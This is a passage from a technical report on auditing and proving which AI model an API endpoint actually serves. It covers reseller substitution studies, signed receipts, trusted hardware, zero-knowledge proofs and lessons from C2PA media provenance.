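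The Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning, while the other providers' versions reasoned every time. When Parikh switched reasoning off at the other providers, all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The endpoint was probably running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off, though the test can't rule out that it was running the older Kimi K2.

Mistral itself runs the Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint. It may be serving a newer release under the old name, or a hidden prompt of 12 tokens may be changing the answers. We can't tell which from the bill, because both releases split text into tokens in the same way.

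The DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint matched Qwen 3.8 27B in the first run and Grok 4.5 in two later ones. It wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning about simple questions, while another provider's version wrote a few hundred at most. The reasoning included the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google", although the endpoint's replies named DeepSeek. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the endpoint wasn't running DeepSeek's weights, but doesn't identify a replacement.

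### What a token count can show

An unusual token count points to added text much more often than to a different model. In Parikh's audit, 19 endpoints charged for more input tokens than other providers of the same model, but 15 of them still matched the model they were labeled as.

Wang and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy when they scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models. Each model's developer publishes a chat template, the fixed text and markers that go around a user's message. The researchers calculated how many tokens a message should contain with this template and compared that with the count the provider reported. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints. Only nine endpoints had a steady surplus, of between 1 and 25 tokens, as a hidden prompt would produce. The 44% therefore measures how often providers depart from the official format in any way, and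 is weak evidence of how often they switch models.

The seller also controls the reported token count. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official services, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did. At one of the five, the researchers could check their account balance, which showed that they had paid for the extra tokens. They couldn't tell whether that relay had added that much text or had only inflated the count.

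A normal billed token count doesn't rule out text having been added to the prompt. Five models on OpenRouter, including GPT-5, gave the current date correctly even though the bill covered only the tokens in the question, so someone must have supplied the date without charging for it.

### Why the rates differ

In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 31 commercial Llama endpoints, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test detects compressed weights and hidden prompts as well as substituted models, so this result is not a rate of model substitution, though people sometimes cite it as one.

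| Audit | Sellers | Models | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Commercial hosts | Open | Answers differ from the published weights' | 11 of 31 endpoints |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | Mostly closed | Another model is the closest match | 11 of 24 endpoints |
| Wu and colleagues | Relays | Closed | Accuracy differs from the official service's | 9 of 20 relays |
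| Parikh | Providers on OpenRouter | Open | Another model is the closest match | 4 of 96 endpoints |

The choice of test can greatly change the share of endpoints flagged. Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the same nine OpenRouter endpoints. Model Equality Testing flagged eight, the rank-based test seven and AgentProv two. The rate varied similarly in Parikh's data, where 22 of the 96 endpoints (about 23%) answered differently from other providers of the same model. Of those 22, 18 still matched their label and four (4% of all endpoints) matched a different model. The evidence of a different model was solid for only one endpoint (1%), the false Maverick.

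The relevant figure depends on what the customer thinks they bought. Cai and colleagues count a compressed version of the right model as a substitution if the provider doesn't disclose the compression. Parikh's method usually wouldn't flag such a version, so the 4% could be too low for a customer who paid for full precision.

The kind of seller probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues found a failure rate of 46% for unofficial resellers, while Parikh found 4% for providers on OpenRouter, and both looked for the closest match. Unofficial resellers can hide their suppliers, and most of those in the study had no company name to protect. OpenRouter names its providers, and they compete with others selling the same model, so an auditor can compare them.

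Sellers might also be more tempted to replace closed models. A host of an open model pays only for computing, while a reseller of GPT-5 normally has to buy every answer from OpenAI, so one that charges less than OpenAI does has to save money somewhere. However, all nine OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues tested on OpenRouter passed a comparison with OpenAI's own service. This suggests that the seller matters more than whether the model is open, although no study has varied one while holding the other fixed.

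None of these samples was random, so they can't establish a rate for the whole market. They also don't separate fraud from error. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes, and Cai and colleagues note that a provider may reroute requests when the requested model is overloaded.

### Research that used a reseller

The audit of unofficial resellers doesn't show that the 187 papers are wrong, because it covered three of the 17 services for a few months in late 2025, after many of the papers had appeared. But readers, and often the authors, can't tell which model produced the papers' results.

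How much a model substitution matters to a paper depends on what the paper claims. If it compares two ways of writing prompts and ran both through the same endpoint on the same days, its conclusion may well hold for whichever model the endpoint served. A paper that reports GPT-5's score on a medical exam has a bigger problem, because the score may belong to a different model.

Safety research is especially likely to be misled, because a reseller's version of a model can look safer than the official one. On one set of harmful requests, disguised by reversing the text, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Someone who tested only a reseller's version would have underestimated how easily this attack works on Google's own service.

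Zhang and colleagues recommend using the developer's own service where possible. Researchers who can't should publish the endpoint's address and claimed model version, the dates and the price. They should test the endpoint before and during the study, and save every raw answer with its token count. On a service like OpenRouter, it also makes sense to use a single provider and name it, since two requests for "Llama 4 Maverick" could reach different models on the same day.

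One of the recommended checks needs a looser limit. Zhang and colleagues would flag an endpoint if its response times vary by more than 15% of their average. But when Lin and colleagues sent repeated requests to the official GPT-4o service, response times varied by 35% to 67%, so the rule would probably flag honest services too.

Saved answers matter most for the four services that have closed, because nobody can test them now. Even a service that is still running may have changed models since the study. For older papers without saved answers, the most accurate wording may be "a service sold as GPT-4o", with the seller's name and the dates. To make a claim about GPT-4o itself, researchers would have to rerun the experiment through OpenAI, if it still offers that version.

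## Cryptographic attestation: signatures, receipts, protected hardware and proofs

Customers of these audited services had to infer which model they were using from its answers. A service could instead generate evidence while the model runs and supply it with each answer. Designs differ mainly in whom a reader still has to trust: the agent's operator, the provider, the processor's maker, or almost nobody.

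### Signed requests and agent credentials

A website usually identifies a visiting program by its User-Agent, a line of text that any program can copy. The Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is drafting a stronger method. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that an agent sign each request and include a web address where its operator publishes the matching public key. The site fetches the key, checks the signature and can recognise the same party on later visits.

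A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It isn't evidence of who operates the agent, which model it runs or whether it is harmless. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. Patchwright could also switch from larch-4.1 to a cheaper model, and its signatures would remain valid.

The smallest permitted signature covers only the site's name and the address of the key. Anyone who copies it can attach it to other requests to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can further limit reuse by also signing the page address and a hash of the request's contents. The proposal became a working-group document in September 2026. The method is already in use, and some deployments still send an older version of the header.

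Other proposals use decentralised identifiers. An agent's controller creates an identifier from a key pair, registers it, often on a blockchain, and collects signed credentials from other parties. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a challenge that the agent must answer with evidence of its current state, such as its workload, before another agent deals with it. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, the operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. The design assumes that issuers grant credentials correctly, so a credential for "runs larch-4.1" is only as reliable as the issuer's own check.

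*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can register a valid identifier, build a good reputation and then secretly swap its model. The paper therefore proposes comparing the agent's behaviour with its declared model, which would probably reintroduce the false accusations that black-box tests produce.

These credentials can therefore support the "Agent" line of Patchwright's record, but not the "Model" line. They also create a privacy risk. Flanagan worries that identifiers for agents will let services link a person's activities across sites. For example, someone might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Each website needs only part of that information, but a shared identifier could let somebody combine the parts.

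### Working through a provider's receipt

A provider is better placed to vouch for the model, and it could sign each answer it sends. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an IETF draft, specifies such a signed receipt, modelled on the signatures that help mail servers detect forged senders.

Suppose Patchwright's harness asks Northmere for a patch and sends a random exchange number with the request. Northmere's server signs the following text, with the hashes shortened here:

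```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry:northmere.entry
selector:key-7
alg:ed25519
model:larch-4.1
provider:northmere.example
exchange-id:pX4v...
request-digest:sha-256=Zk81...
signed-at:2026-12-02T09:14:31Z
content-length:1842

(the 1,842 bytes of the reply)
```

To check the receipt, the harness looks up Northmere in a signed public register of providers. It must look up the provider it meant to contact, not the one named in the receipt, because an impostor's receipt would point to the impostor's own valid entry. The harness uses "key-7" from Northmere's entry to check the signature against the exact bytes it received. It then confirms that Northmere has registered the model larch-4.1, that the exchange number matches its own, and that the time is within five minutes of the reply's arrival. Northmere also publishes a hash of its keys under its own internet domain, so whoever runs the register can't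 quietly insert different ones.

| Line | What a valid receipt shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| provider | Someone with Northmere's key signed the reply | Whether Northmere or a subcontractor ran the model |
| model | Northmere gave this name for this reply | Whether larch-4.1 produced it |
| exchange-id | The receipt belongs to this request, not an earlier one | What else happened in the session |
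| request-digest | Which request Northmere signed for | What Northmere added before the model read it |
| content | Nobody changed the reply after signing | Whether the reply is any good |

Such receipts would be most useful against resellers. Suppose a reseller charges for larch-4.1 but forwards the request to Northmere's cheaper larch-mini. The reseller can't forge a receipt without Northmere's key. If it passes on the genuine receipt, the model line reads "larch-mini". If Northmere has publicly committed to signing every reply, the client can treat a missing receipt as a failure. Many of the suspected substitutions at unofficial resellers would have been obvious if the developers had signed their models' answers and the customers had checked the signatures.

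The receipt gives much less protection against Northmere itself. Northmere can still sign a receipt that names "larch-4.1" for a reply from a smaller model. It can also register a vague name, such as "larch-4", and use it for several versions. A government could secretly order a provider to serve an altered model under the usual name, and the receipts would look the same.

A provider can also undermine old receipts. If Northmere reports that key-7 was stolen, every receipt signed with that key becomes invalid, and an outsider can't tell whether the report is true. Flores therefore recommends that clients keep the result of their original check and a copy of the register from that day.

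### Public logs and records of routing

An append-only log would make it harder to alter past records unnoticed. The log's operator combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, which independent witnesses sign. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the log's hash no longer matches the one the witnesses signed. Flores suggests such a log for the register of providers but leaves it to future work.

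*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a public log of what agents do. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, because it sees the request directly and doesn't belong to the agent's operator. It encrypts the contents so that only the agent's owner can read them, then publishes the result. With this receipt, the engineer looking for whoever deleted a storage folder could rely on the storage company's signature instead of a variable on a laptop. The log makes changes to its entries detectable, but it can't show that the service logged every request or that a recorded model name is true.

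Gateways that choose among several providers need a record of the choice. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) describes receipts with separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered, plus a list of the companies the request passed through. A gateway may hide an exact version or a supplier's name if it records the omission and the reason in the receipt. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) let the client decide in advance which fallback models the gateway may use. The gateway's software runs in protected hardware and signs a record of the route and the bill. In most cases this added less than half a millisecond per request. The record shows which provider the gateway called, but the client must still trust that provider about which model answered.

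*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, adds a hash of the model's weights to each receipt. Other signed records link that hash to the training data, to any compression of the weights, and to the server that ran them. For an open-weight model, a client can compare the hash with one computed from the published files. But the provider computes the hash in the receipt, so a dishonest provider could run a different model and still put the expected name and hash in the receipt.

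Both receipt drafts are proposals by individuals. Sharif's expired in October 2026 and Flores's lasts until February 2027. In August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses, and nobody was operating the register.

Anthropic and Google sign part of their output, but outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where an answer came from. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its own servers can recognise them when a customer's software sends them back. Google does something similar for reasoning and tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a follow-up request if a required signature is missing. Since both companies already sign a great deal of output, the cost of signing probably isn't what stops them from issuing public receipts.

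### How protected hardware vouches for a model

A trusted execution environment moves some of the trust from the provider to the maker of the processor. Cai and colleagues built a model service of this kind, using a protected virtual machine together with the protected mode of an Nvidia graphics card. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine whose memory the provider's staff can't read or change from outside.
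2. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. These hashes form the measurement.
3. The settings include a hash of the disk. A small start-up program checks the disk against it, which extends the measurement to the program that runs the model.
4. That program hashes the weights and checks that they match the hash listed for the model's name.
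5. The program also creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected machine.
6. The processor signs a report, often called a quote, that contains the measurement. The report has to cover the new public key too, or somebody could pair a genuine report with another machine's key.
7. The client checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with one calculated from the published software. It then opens an encrypted connection using the key from the report.

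The client now knows that replies on this connection come from the measured program, but the connection leaves no evidence to show a third party. To provide that evidence, the program must also sign each reply. Sharif's format supports this with a record that pairs the hardware's report with the key that signs the replies.

This evidence can establish which weights the program loaded and at what precision. It can also establish what the system prompt is, if the prompt is part of the measured software. Someone still has to inspect that software for code that calls another model.

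Cai and colleagues' design requires the program to be public but lets the weights stay secret. A closed model's name is then just an alias for a hash of its weights. With that hash, a client can tell whether "larch-4.1" is the same file today as last month, which black-box tests of a developer's own service can't establish. The hash alone doesn't show whether that file is the model Northmere advertised, but an auditor with access to the weights could check this by testing the model and publishing the hash.

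Developers can use the same mechanism to protect their weights from customers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes how to send encrypted weights to a customer's own machines. A separate service releases the decryption key only if the machine's report matches software the developer has approved. In a demonstration, the service released a key to the approved software and refused it to a changed version, but both reports were synthetic and the demonstration used no protected hardware. A customer with such a system would control the machine that runs larch-4.1, so they would rely much less on Northmere's word about what ran.

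### The cost of protected hardware, and attacks on it

Several teams have measured how much protected mode slows a model down:

| Measurement | Graphics card | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 1 request at a time | Nvidia H100 | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | Nvidia H100 | 2.9% |
| Chrapek and Copik | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | Nvidia B200 | 1–3% |
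| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Nvidia B200 | 30–40% |

Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay for each operation, so it matters less when the card handles many requests together. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the slowdown shrank with larger batches and longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, attribute the 30–40% slowdown to avoidable settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in a low figure, although theirs is close to the one Cai and colleagues measured under load. Users may notice the wait for the first word more, but in Cai and colleagues' test it rose by only 6 milliseconds (9%) with one request and 11 milliseconds (16%) with 64.

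More seriously, the manufacturer's signature may not be reliable. In 2025, researchers reported that someone with physical access to a server could place inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory and obtain protected data. In some cases they recovered keys used to sign attestation reports, which let them produce valid reports for software that had no protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks requiring this kind of physical access.

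That answer may satisfy a company that rents servers and worries about other tenants. It is less reassuring for a client who suspects the provider, because a provider that runs its own data centre has the access the attack needs. The evidence is stronger if the provider rents its machines from a separate cloud company, since the two would have to cooperate to forge a report.

### Running the model again

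If a verifier has the weights, it can run the same prompt and compare the results, but comparing the text alone doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to small Llama and Gemma models with random word choice switched off, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Different hardware and software round numbers slightly differently, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

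*EigenAI* (2026) removes these differences by fixing the software package, the type of graphics card, its driver and the random seed. A second run then produces the same bytes, so any mismatch shows that something changed. The operator also publishes a signed receipt with the encrypted request and answer so that they are available for a later rerun. Checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, so this is practical mainly for spot checks and disputes.

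Other methods compare the model's internal numbers and tolerate small differences. With TOPLOC, the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, and a verifier with the same weights computes its own and compares the two. A simpler variant uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word. Cai and colleagues found that these can detect even the compression of a model's weights, but that they vary somewhat across hardware and software. The client also depends on the provider to supply them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely words at each position, and Anthropic returned none.

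*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that such checks work when the verifier has the weights, the complete prompt and the random seed. A customer of a closed model has only their own part of the prompt, so the checks suit companies that host open models.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) adapts the idea to closed models. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to one set of weights. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible next words. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and collects the answers. It then reveals itself and demands a proof that the scores fit the committed model. By then the provider can't change the scores or forward the question to the genuine model. If a provider substitutes 5% of its answers and the auditor checks 100 at random, the auditor will pick at least one substitute 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100).

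### Proofs that reveal nothing about the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation followed certain rules without seeing its secret inputs. For a language model, it could show that a committed set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights or the hidden prompt. The client wouldn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker.

The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites about 15 seconds to prove one output of an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, and describes models about the size of GPT-2 as the upper limit. Progress since then has been fast. Song reports that a recent system, FlashProve, takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as eight H100 cards take to read the prompt. Proofs from such systems also cover a simplified version of the model that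 uses whole numbers. The model that serves customers rounds differently, so an honest provider may sometimes be unable to produce a proof.

Song's own design, from November 2026, leaves the running model unchanged. The provider commits in advance to the weights, number formats, hidden prompt and rule for choosing words. While the model runs, added software records its intermediate results without changing them. After the answer is finished, a background program commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the results is correct, within the rounding error expected for each step.

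The size of the sample depends on how much cheating the client will tolerate. Suppose a provider computes half of the steps wrongly. The chance that 105 random samples all miss the bad steps is 0.5^105, or 2^−105. But the provider derives the random choices by hashing its own commitment, so it could keep changing the commitment until the samples happen to miss. If it tries 2^64 times, its chance of success is at most:

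```
2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41    (about 1 in 2 trillion)
```

By default, Song uses three groups of 105 samples, 315 in all. A provider could still skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even the default catches the most common kind of substitution, because a cheaper model would get practically every step of its answer wrong. Each answer has its own proof, so sending only some requests to the cheaper model doesn't help the provider.

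Generating one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics card. That run used 153 samples and needed an outside party to supply the randomness. Checking a proof of this size takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Song also ran the system on a 4-billion-parameter model. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song proved only part of the computation, and the relevant pieces of the weights were public. It is also unclear whether the faster version hides everything it should, which matters a great deal to the owner of a closed model. For now, the method is a research prototype for models much smaller than those behind most coding agents.

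### VET and records of web sessions

An agent usually combines a remote model with several tools, and no single kind of evidence suits them all. VET, the framework by Grigor and colleagues, starts with an identity document that lists each component and how to check it. Patchwright's document might specify one kind of proof for larch-4.1 at Northmere's address and another for a service that looks up software versions. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document, so listing a different model produces a different identity.

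For models behind a remote service, Grigor and colleagues recommend web proofs. A third party called a notary helps set up the encrypted connection between the harness and the provider. The harness can't complete the session alone, so it can't invent the provider's replies. The notary never sees the readable text, but it signs a commitment to the transcript at the end. The operator can then show selected parts to a verifier and hide others, such as passwords.

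Unlike signed receipts, web proofs need no cooperation from the provider, and a public notary service already exists. They can show which server replied and what it sent, including the model name in its response. They don't show that the name is true; VET assumes that the provider behaves honestly. In their tests, Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through another company, RedPill, so a web proof of that session would show only that RedPill's server had answered.

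The table gives the average time for one message and its reply, including a cheaper alternative in which a proxy in protected hardware forwards the messages:

| Model | Direct | Protected proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
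| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

The proxy is faster, but it handles the readable text, so an operator with a secret prompt has to trust the hardware to keep the prompt private. Web proofs slow down over a long session because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request. The notaries that Grigor and colleagues set up could handle 64 kilobytes in each direction, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English, and the public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing text. Coding agents often send much more than that.

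Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that attached proofs to its decisions. The agent took 5.8 seconds per decision with web proofs for the model and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. That is acceptable for occasional trades, but the proofs would add several minutes to a job for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

### What anyone can prove about a session

A hash shows that a transcript hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the transcript is complete. Patchwright's operator could run a task ten times, keep the best session and publish a valid hash of it. Grigor and colleagues list this kind of selection among the things VET can't prevent, along with presenting an old proof as new.

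Linking the hashes helps reveal gaps inside a record. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) does this for answers that arrive in pieces. Each piece's hash includes the previous hash, and the first includes the hash of the request. A harness could link the 40 replies of session 7f3c91e0 in the same way. If someone then deleted reply 17, the hashes from that point on would no longer match. But the first 30 replies would still form a valid chain if someone deleted the last ten, so the record also needs a signed closing entry that gives the total number of replies. Even with that entry, the record would not reveal an exchange that the harness never added to the chain.

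Finding such an omission takes a record that the harness doesn't control. The provider could number the replies within each session and sign the numbers, so that a missing reply would leave a gap. Sharif's receipts have sequence numbers, but the draft doesn't tie them to a single customer's session. Receipts from the services the agent used can also help. If the storage company has a signed request to delete a folder and the agent's log has no such request, the log is incomplete.

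Even a complete set of receipts may leave out the most important text. Flores gives two example rules for what the signature on a streamed answer covers, and both include only the text addressed to the user, not the model's reasoning or the details of its tool calls. A coding agent makes most of its changes through tool calls, so a valid receipt could cover the sentence "I've fixed the bug" but not the edit itself.

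Hidden prompts are even harder to verify, because a hash of the request covers only what the client sent. Guan states that AEX can't show that the provider added nothing. Protected hardware can cover added text by measuring it, and zero-knowledge proofs can cover it by committing to it in advance. With either method, the client may learn only that the hidden prompt hasn't changed, not what it contains.

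Publishing hashes can also reveal private requests. Anyone who sees the hash of a short or predictable request can hash likely versions until one matches. Guan's format can mix in a random value, so that two identical requests have different hashes and an observer can't link them. But the service sends this value back with the receipt, so anyone who has the receipt can still guess the request this way. Encrypting the whole receipt for the agent's owner, as in *Notarized Agents*, protects requests better, but then outsiders can check a session only if the owner agrees to reveal it.

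## What C2PA and software bills of materials show about declared origin

Receipts for model output are mostly still proposals, so there is little evidence of how well they would work in everyday use. Two older systems, C2PA and software bills of materials (SBOMs), give some idea. C2PA is an open standard that attaches signed records of origin and editing to media files. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

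The C2PA standard takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which released the first version in December 2021. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft.

### Inside a C2PA manifest

The signed record is called a manifest. Suppose Northmere, the invented provider from the Patchwright example, also runs an image generator. Under version 2.3 of the specification, published by C2PA (2026), its software would build a manifest for each picture as follows:

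1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One describes how the picture came about, and another contains a hash of the image data.
2. It creates a claim that refers to these assertions.
3. It signs the claim with Northmere's private key.
4. It adds a certificate that links the key to Northmere's product.
5. It embeds the whole manifest in the image file.

A program called a validator then checks the manifest for a reader. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on the C2PA trust list of approved issuers. A second list covers the services that supply trusted timestamps, according to C2PA (2025). In simplified form, the manifest might look like this:

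```
Assertion     action: created
              source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
              software agent: Northmere Image 3
Assertion     hash of the image data: 5d0c91...
Claim         refers to both assertions
Signature     made with Northmere's private key
Certificate   issued to Northmere's image generator
```

C2PA's implementation guidance gives "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" as the source type for a generative model's output. The "software agent" field names the AI tool and can be plain text.

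The validator will detect later changes to the picture or the tool's name, but not a name that was already false when Northmere signed it. For example, Northmere could label a picture "Image 3" when the older Image 2 had made it. The source type is also the signer's claim. The signing tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative (2026) lets the user choose between values such as "digitalCapture", for a camera photo, and "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".

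C2PA's guiding principles limit validation to checking whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attackers who replace a file's manifest with a new one containing different assertions.

A C2PA claim lists the assertions its signer made separately from those the signer's software only gathered, and this separation would be useful in agent records. If Patchwright's harness used the format, it would list the session identifier as its own assertion and the model name it copied from Northmere's reply as a gathered one. A reader could then see that the harness wasn't attesting to the model name.

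The C2PA trust list covers only hardware and software. Version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, removed the fields that identified people. A trusted signature therefore identifies a product, such as a camera or an image generator, not the person using it. For an agent, the same rule would separate what the harness declares from what its operator declares.

### The camera that signed other cameras' pictures

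Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in an update on 27 August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Horshack had two Z6 III cameras and turned on signing in only one. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved the memory card to the signing camera, which can combine two exposures into one image. He chose the stored picture as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on, so it was black. The camera signed the combined image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online validator accepted it.

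Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. In both cases the cryptography worked and the camera's key made a genuine signature, but the camera's software didn't check where the first exposure came from. A harness that signs "larch-4.1" because it requested that model has the same weakness, since it didn't observe which model answered.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In a notice reproduced in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon warned users that they could no longer use the credentials on existing images as proof of origin. Honest photographers lost their proof, as Horshack did, because revoking a certificate affects every image signed with it. Cameras that already had certificates could still sign images after the suspension, until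 their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

Even the revocation had little effect on what readers saw. PetaPixel reported that the available validators didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When users forced the check, Horshack's images failed.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel had already described forced checks failing in September.

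### Gaps in what the signature covers

The Nikon case involved one company's software, but Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in the specification too. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. If a validator checks, it must query an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is viewing. The researchers consider downloading a list of all revoked certificates better for privacy, but the specification forbids it.

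The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and no validator detected the change because the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. They then changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone stores the location in a part of the file that is deliberately left unsigned so that people can remove it for privacy. One validator displayed the false location with no warning. An agent's receipt could mislead readers in the same way if it displayed an unsigned model name beside a signed reply.

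Provenance records can also stop validating over time. Under C2PA's specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp. Yet an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. An agent's receipts would need to remain verifiable for at least as long as the code they describe lasts, which may be decades.

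*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes the coalition's certification programme as verifying that products conform to the specification. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine how a product works. They advise against using C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Version 2.3 of the specification includes some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. Their criticism matters less where nobody has a reason to cheat, as when an AI company wants other sites to recognise its pictures.

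### What happens when people upload a file

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, and that TikTok has labelled over 3 billion pieces of content. TikTok combines C2PA with other methods, so the 3 billion figure isn't a count of C2PA manifests.

AI companies have adopted C2PA unevenly. In March 2026, the publication Indicator found that Google was adding C2PA data more consistently than in October 2025. Meta didn't appear to add any to pictures from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta marks its AI images in a different metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't.

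A manifest often disappears when somebody uploads the file. Platforms usually recompress images and videos into a new file, and the metadata may not carry over. According to C2PA's security guidance, the standard can't prevent the complete removal of a manifest. The Washington Post tested platforms with an AI-generated video, and none of them kept the C2PA data, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description viewers had to click to see.

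Other audits measured how often platforms put their own label on AI content:

| Audit | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on the same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Output of ten AI tools, with origin data, on four platforms | 61% |

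In its earlier audit, Indicator counted 169 correct labels. Its figures were lower partly because some AI tools added no C2PA data. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded only content that carried standard signals of its origin, so their 61% is a better measure of the platforms' own performance.

A platform can read the manifest, add its own label and then discard the signed data, so a label doesn't show that the manifest survived. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly remove the signals after upload. Viewers then have to trust the platform because they can no longer check the signature.

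Missing provenance data is therefore weak evidence that a picture is a real photo. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined public posts on politically and socially sensitive topics, where platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. The lack of an agent's trailer is also weak evidence that code was written without an agent.

C2PA has a partial remedy for pictures that lose their manifest. A company can store the manifest in a separate database and put an invisible watermark in the picture, or compute a fingerprint of its visible features. Someone who finds a copy without a manifest can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the original record. But *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports that attackers can craft a different picture that matches the fingerprint, so a lookup returns the original picture's genuine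 record.

Watermarks are harder to preserve in text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* explains that paraphrasing can remove a text watermark and that attackers can forge one in other text.

### Plain text and source code

Coding agents mostly produce text, which C2PA now covers. Version 2.3 added support for plain-text files, and version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher, which wrote C2PA's text specification and sells related services, supports all three in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

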